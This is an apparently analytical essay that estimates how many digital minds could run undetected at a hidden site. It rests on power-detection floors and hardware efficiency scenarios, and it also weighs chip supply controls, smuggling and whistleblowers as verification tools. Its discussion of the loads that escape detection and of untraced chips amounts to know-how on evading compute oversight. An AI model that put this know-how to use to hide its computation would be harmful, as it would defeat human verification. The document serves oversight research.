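Some of these inputs are much better known than others, so each needs to be labelled as measured, projected or assumed. The 10 MW floor is measured, though only on one small sample of data centres. The 100 kW floor is assumed, because nobody has tried such an intrusive search. The computing rates are also assumed, at 10^15 operations a second for the reference mind and 10^18 for the heavy mind. The energy figures range from manufacturers' ratings to a physical limit multiplied by a guessed factor.

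### Adding the overhead

Epoch AI estimates the overhead of an AI data centre from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. For each watt the AI chips use, the whole server uses 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and links between chips. Switches and management computers multiply this by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion multiply it by another 1.4 at peak load:

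1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

The AI chips therefore use about 40% of the site's power. At this ratio, an H100 rated at 700 watts needs about 1.7 kW of site power. Other estimates are lower. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 1 kW per H100, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each.

Newer chips do more work per watt. The estimate for Google's newest Omaha building was about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, including all overheads, so 1 kW is a fair starting value for a site with 2026 hardware. At that rate, a site could hold 10,000 reference minds under 10 MW, while one still running H100s might hold 5,900.

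### The scenarios

The table for the reference mind divides this 1 kW by the gain expected from each type of hardware. The calculation assumes that memory, networking, power conversion and cooling all improve by the same factor as the processors. This assumption favors the operator, so the counts for improved hardware are close to upper limits.

| Hardware | Status of the energy figure | Power per reference mind | Minds under 10 MW | Minds under 100 kW |
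|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2026 | Measured, mainly as makers' ratings | 1 kW | 10,000 | 100 |
| Reversible chips with Ice River's gain of 1.41 | Measured by the company on a small circuit | 710 W | 14,000 | 140 |
| Ordinary chips improved 200-fold | Projected | 5 W | 2 million | 20,000 |
| Reversible chips with a 4,000-fold gain | Projected | 0.25 W | 40 million | 400,000 |
| Landauer's limit with 10^4 bits erased per operation | Physical limit, assumed number of bits | 0.03 W | 350 million | 3.5 million |

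A heavy mind needs a thousand times as much power:

| Hardware | Power per heavy mind | Minds under 10 MW | Minds under 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2026 | 1 MW | 10 | None at full speed |
| Reversible chips with Ice River's gain of 1.41 | 710 kW | 14 | None at full speed |
| Ordinary chips improved 200-fold | 5 kW | 2,000 | 20 |
| Reversible chips with a 4,000-fold gain | 250 W | 40,000 | 400 |
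| Landauer's limit with 10^4 bits erased per operation | 29 W | 350,000 | 3,500 |

If each digital mind needs a lot of computation, heat and power detection is a fairly strong check today. A search sensitive enough to detect 100 kW could rule out even one such mind running at full speed, and a satellite search could rule out more than ten at a site. If a mind needs only 10^15 operations a second, the same satellite search could miss as many minds at a site as a small town has people.

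### Checking the projected rows

The 200-fold gain for ordinary chips is relative to the H100, and a 2026 site has already achieved part of it. Dividing the H100's 1.7 kW by the 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated gives about 8 watts per reference mind, or 1.2 million minds under 10 MW. One standard deviation in their model is a factor of five, which gives a range of 240,000 to 6 million minds. The difference between 5 and 8 watts is small compared with that uncertainty.

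The 4,000-fold projection for reversible chips has some support from modelling. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) studied how to convert standard CMOS gates to adiabatic ones. They found about a tenfold saving with a pessimistic model of a 32-nanometre transistor, and predicted savings of up to 10,000-fold for then-emerging low-leakage transistors. With savings in that range, between 100,000 and 100 million reference minds could run under 10 MW, depending mostly on the transistors.

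That row also leaves out the cost of clearing a mind's old states. Suppose an ordinary chip uses 4,000 times as much energy as one reversible step, and erasing a checkpoint costs the same. With eight checkpoints in memory, the longest block is 64 steps, which takes at least 531 reversible moves. The energy for each step the mind advances is then:

(531 + 4,000) / 64 ≈ 71 reversible moves

The energy saving drops from 4,000-fold to about 56-fold. Each reference mind then needs 18 watts, so 560,000 fit under 10 MW, fewer than on the best ordinary chips. The 56-fold figure is illustrative, and the saving could be larger, because more memory would allow longer blocks and erasing only the changed parts of a state would use less energy. Still, reaching the 40 million minds in the table requires a program that avoids nearly all of this extra energy use.

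The assumed 10^4 erased bits per operation is realistic for current designs. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, and they think at least a third of those transistors serve that arithmetic. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, about 5,000 to 15,000 switch per operation. Counting each switch as one erased bit gives roughly 10^4. A 16-bit multiplier alone might need only 4,800 transistors, of which 480 would switch under the same assumption. If each operation erased only 480 bits, about 7 billion reference minds running at Landauer's limit would fit under 10 MW.

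### When only the AI chips improve

A saving confined to the AI chips would have far less effect than the tables suggest. By Epoch AI's ratios, every watt in the chips comes with 0.74 watts in other computing equipment. If that equipment stays the same while cooling and power losses shrink in proportion to the load, the new power per mind is:

1 kW × (1/gain + 0.74) / 1.74

With Ice River's gain of 1.41, each reference mind draws about 830 watts, so 12,000 fit under 10 MW instead of 14,000. With a 4,000-fold gain, each draws about 430 watts, and only 23,000 fit. That number would barely rise even if the AI chips used no energy.

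The share of power used by AI chips varies between sites. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that these chips can account for 50% to 60% of the energy used in the largest cloud companies' facilities. At 60%, replacing them with chips that used no power would cut a facility's total 2.5-fold if everything else stayed the same.

Engineers will also improve the rest of the equipment, and a machine designed only to run minds might need less of it. Even so, a claimed gain of thousands of times needs evidence that memory, networking and power supplies can match it.

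### Changing one assumption at a time

The baseline of 10,000 reference minds under 10 MW responds very unevenly to changes in its inputs:

| Changed assumption | Minds at one site |
|---|---|
| Chips work at a quarter of their peak rate but draw full power | 2,500 |
| The search finds sites down to 3.2 MW | 3,200 |
| The site uses H100s with Epoch AI's full overhead | 5,900 |
| 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough | 20,000 |
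| Minds run at a tenth of normal speed | 100,000 |
| A mind needs 10^17 operations a second | 100 |
| A mind needs 10^13 operations a second | 1,000,000 |

The 3.2 MW in the table is the size of the largest data centre that Clymer's classifier missed. Using it as the floor instead of 10 MW changes the estimated number of unseen minds by a factor of three, and lowering the floor from 10 MW to 100 kW changes it by a factor of 100. The plausible range for a mind's computing rate changes it by a factor of 10,000. An assessor should therefore give results for several computing rates before making small corrections to the sensor or overhead figures.

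### What 1,000 hidden minds would draw

The same arithmetic can start from a number of minds to find the load a search would have to detect. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the average American household's electricity use at about 29,000 watt-hours a day, or 1.2 kW continuously. An ordinary office building gives off about 70 watts per square metre.

| Hardware | 1,000 reference minds | Similar load | 1,000 heavy minds | Similar load |
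|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2026 | 1 MW | A large hotel or hospital | 1 GW | One of the largest AI data centres |
| Gain of 1.41 | 710 kW | Offices of 10,000 m² | 710 MW | The bitcoin mine at Rockdale |
| Ordinary chips, 200-fold | 5 kW | Four homes | 5 MW | An office tower of 70,000 m² |
| Reversible, 4,000-fold | 250 W | A fifth of one home | 250 kW | Offices of 3,600 m² |
| Landauer's limit | 29 W | Three 10-watt light bulbs | 29 kW | Two dozen homes |

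On 2026 hardware, 1,000 reference minds would show up on a utility's list of large, steady customers, along with many hotels and hospitals. If hardware became 200 times more energy-efficient, they would draw as much power as four homes, and no search for unusual loads could find them. Near Landauer's limit, they would use less power than the building's lights.

A thousand heavy minds would be impossible to overlook today. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, enough for about 1,500 heavy minds. Even after a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, 1,000 heavy minds would draw as much power as a large office tower, and a government with access to electricity records could investigate that use.

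### Whether ordinary progress comes first

Ice River's 1.41-fold gain equals about nine months of ordinary progress if chips improve 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a slower rate, at which the gain equals one year of progress. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which has entries up to September 2026, still uses the 40% rate. TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* expresses doubt that the chip will persuade the largest data-centre operators to invest.

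Whether ordinary hardware progress defeats the check depends on how many hidden minds a society can tolerate. Suppose a regulator accepts up to 1,000 reference minds at one site. A detection floor of 10 MW is already too high, because it leaves room for 10,000. A 100 kW floor leaves room for only 100 today, but it would fail once hardware became more than ten times as efficient. That would take about five years at the faster rate and seven at the slower one, so even the most intrusive search would fail between 2031 and 2033. Vaire hopes for a 4,000-fold gain 10 to 15 years from 2025, which would be after that search had failed.

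Better software could make detection fail sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. The efficiency of running a trained system may improve at a different rate, but the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the energy used per AI task is also falling, at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. These gains apply to minds that are language models, but brain emulations use different programs and might not benefit.

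Ordinary chips will eventually stop becoming more efficient, at an estimated limit of 8 watts per mind. A 2026 site would use 1 kW per mind, which leaves room for about a 120-fold improvement. Chips would reach the limit in about 2036 if they improved 1.6-fold a year, or 2040 at 1.4-fold. The earlier date of 2033 came from applying the faster rate from the H100's release onward, but whole sites seem to have since improved more slowly than that.

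Beyond that limit, reversible hardware could determine how useful the check remains, especially for heavy minds. With ordinary chips at their limit, about 12 heavy minds could run under 100 kW, a number some societies might tolerate. A 4,000-fold gain would raise that number to 400. Reversible hardware could also matter sooner if ordinary chips stopped improving quickly well before their limit.

### How to read a negative result

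A search that finds nothing should lead to a dated statement about the largest population that could still be there. With a 10 MW floor, an assessor could write:

As of October 2026, no unconcealed site in the area searched is likely to be running more than 10,000 reference minds, or more than 10 heavy minds, at normal speed.

The estimate should assume the most efficient hardware an operator could plausibly have, since an assessor can learn little about the best site from the average one. This estimate covers a single site, so a national figure also needs a limit on the number of sites or on the hardware available to them.

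The statement also needs an expiry date. If the search will tolerate T minds at one site and currently leaves room for N, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then:

years until the result expires = ln(T / N) / ln(g)

For a 100 kW floor with T = 1,000, N = 100 and g = 1.6, the formula gives 4.9 years. It assumes steady progress, so the assessor should recalculate once a year. A new generation of chips, a program that runs a mind with less computing, or an independent measurement of a reversible computer would be a reason to recalculate immediately.

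A search that finds nothing lowers the probability only of sites it could have detected. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a hidden site existed above the detection floor, and the search had a 90% chance of finding such a site. Finding nothing lowers the probability that it exists to about 1%. If the search could not have detected a site below the floor, the probability that one exists does not change.

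Several errors can make a negative result look stronger or weaker than it is:

- Fixing the threshold in chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That much computing draws about 10 MW in 2026. After a tenfold gain in efficiency it would draw 1 MW, and the claim might no longer hold. Sensors respond to watts, so the floor should be in watts.
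- Treating an H100-equivalent as a fixed number of minds. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.
- Applying a device's saving to a whole facility. Fanatical Futurist (2025) describes how MIT's reversible chips of the 1990s recovered energy inside the circuit, only for the external power supply to lose it again. A meter at the wall might have shown no saving.
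- Multiplying gains that overlap. The 4,000-fold projection already includes some benefit from better transistors, so it can't simply be multiplied by the 200-fold gain for ordinary chips.
- Mixing number formats. A 4-bit operation takes roughly a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, so pairing the efficiency of 4-bit chips with a mind that needs 16-bit numbers overstates the count 16-fold.
- Confusing rated power with actual use. Epoch AI notes that a chip's rating is its maximum draw. A site that is often idle uses less on average than its ratings suggest.

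### Evidence that remains when heat is low

A mind that needs little energy still needs hardware, which someone has to make and sell. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced. If each of those chips could run one reference mind, together they could run a million hidden minds worldwide, or about 1,000 heavy ones. Spreading the chips over more sites would not raise this limit.

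With efficient hardware, the number of hidden minds may be limited more by how much computing power an operator can obtain than by heat. If energy efficiency improved 4,000-fold, 40 million reference minds could run on under 10 MW, but they would need as much computing power as 27 sites the size of Colossus 2.

Reversible chips would probably require more devices than ordinary ones, because they save energy by running slowly. If each chip could match an H100 at full speed but ran at a hundredth of that speed, a thousand reference minds would need 100,000 chips instead of 1,000. The extra chips might not need a much larger building, because slower, cooler chips can sit closer together, as FirstPrinciples explains. Purchase records would therefore be better evidence than the size of the site.

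Superconducting hardware needs refrigeration, and a large population of minds would require many laboratory-sized coolers or one large helium plant. Orders and maintenance records for this equipment could lead inspectors to a site. Hospitals and laboratories also use cryogenic equipment, so a purchase alone wouldn't prove that a site was running digital minds.

People can also reveal a site whose heat is undetectable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as three of its six main methods, and treats satellite images as a supplement. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. A 10 MW site needs builders, electricians and suppliers, but one person could run a single machine.

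### Why chip supply is easier to control

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller thresholds weaken control of the chip supply less than they weaken searches for hidden sites. An inspector can follow a chip from the factory to a monitored building in the same way whether the law allows ten unmonitored chips or ten thousand. Theft becomes easier when an operator needs fewer chips, but there is no particular number of chips below which the method stops working.

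The argument depends on how few companies make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip, refusing by default any transfer outside the monitored system, and halting production at factories that inspectors cannot track.

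If these controls worked, a search for hidden sites would be needed only once, to find chips that already existed when the limit began. The controls would also greatly help heat checks, because they would stop the supply of more efficient chips, the main reason a fixed detection floor becomes less useful. An old chip doesn't become more efficient, so a hidden stock of 2026 chips would still need about 1 kW per reference mind years later, unless the programs improved.

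Several conditions have to hold, and a limit on minds strains most of them:

- The minds must need AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that small AI systems already run on a personal laptop. If a society decided that some of these systems were minds, tracking AI chips would miss them.
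- Smuggling must stay small. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 for an H100, that would buy up to 100,000 chips, enough for 100,000 reference minds.
- The share that escapes must fall over time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a constant 1% went missing, the hidden computing added each quarter would grow at the same rate, faster than chips gain efficiency.
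- Governments must be able to carry out the controls. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may cause failure sooner.
- The supply chain must stay concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this for the coming years, but they acknowledge that secret factories become more feasible as the computing needed for a violation falls.

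Reversible hardware could weaken the last condition. Vaire told eeNews Europe that it made its test chip in a 22-nanometre process, which does not need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and it declined to name the factory. If useful reversible chips could be made without the newest manufacturing technology, inspectors would also have to monitor many older factories.
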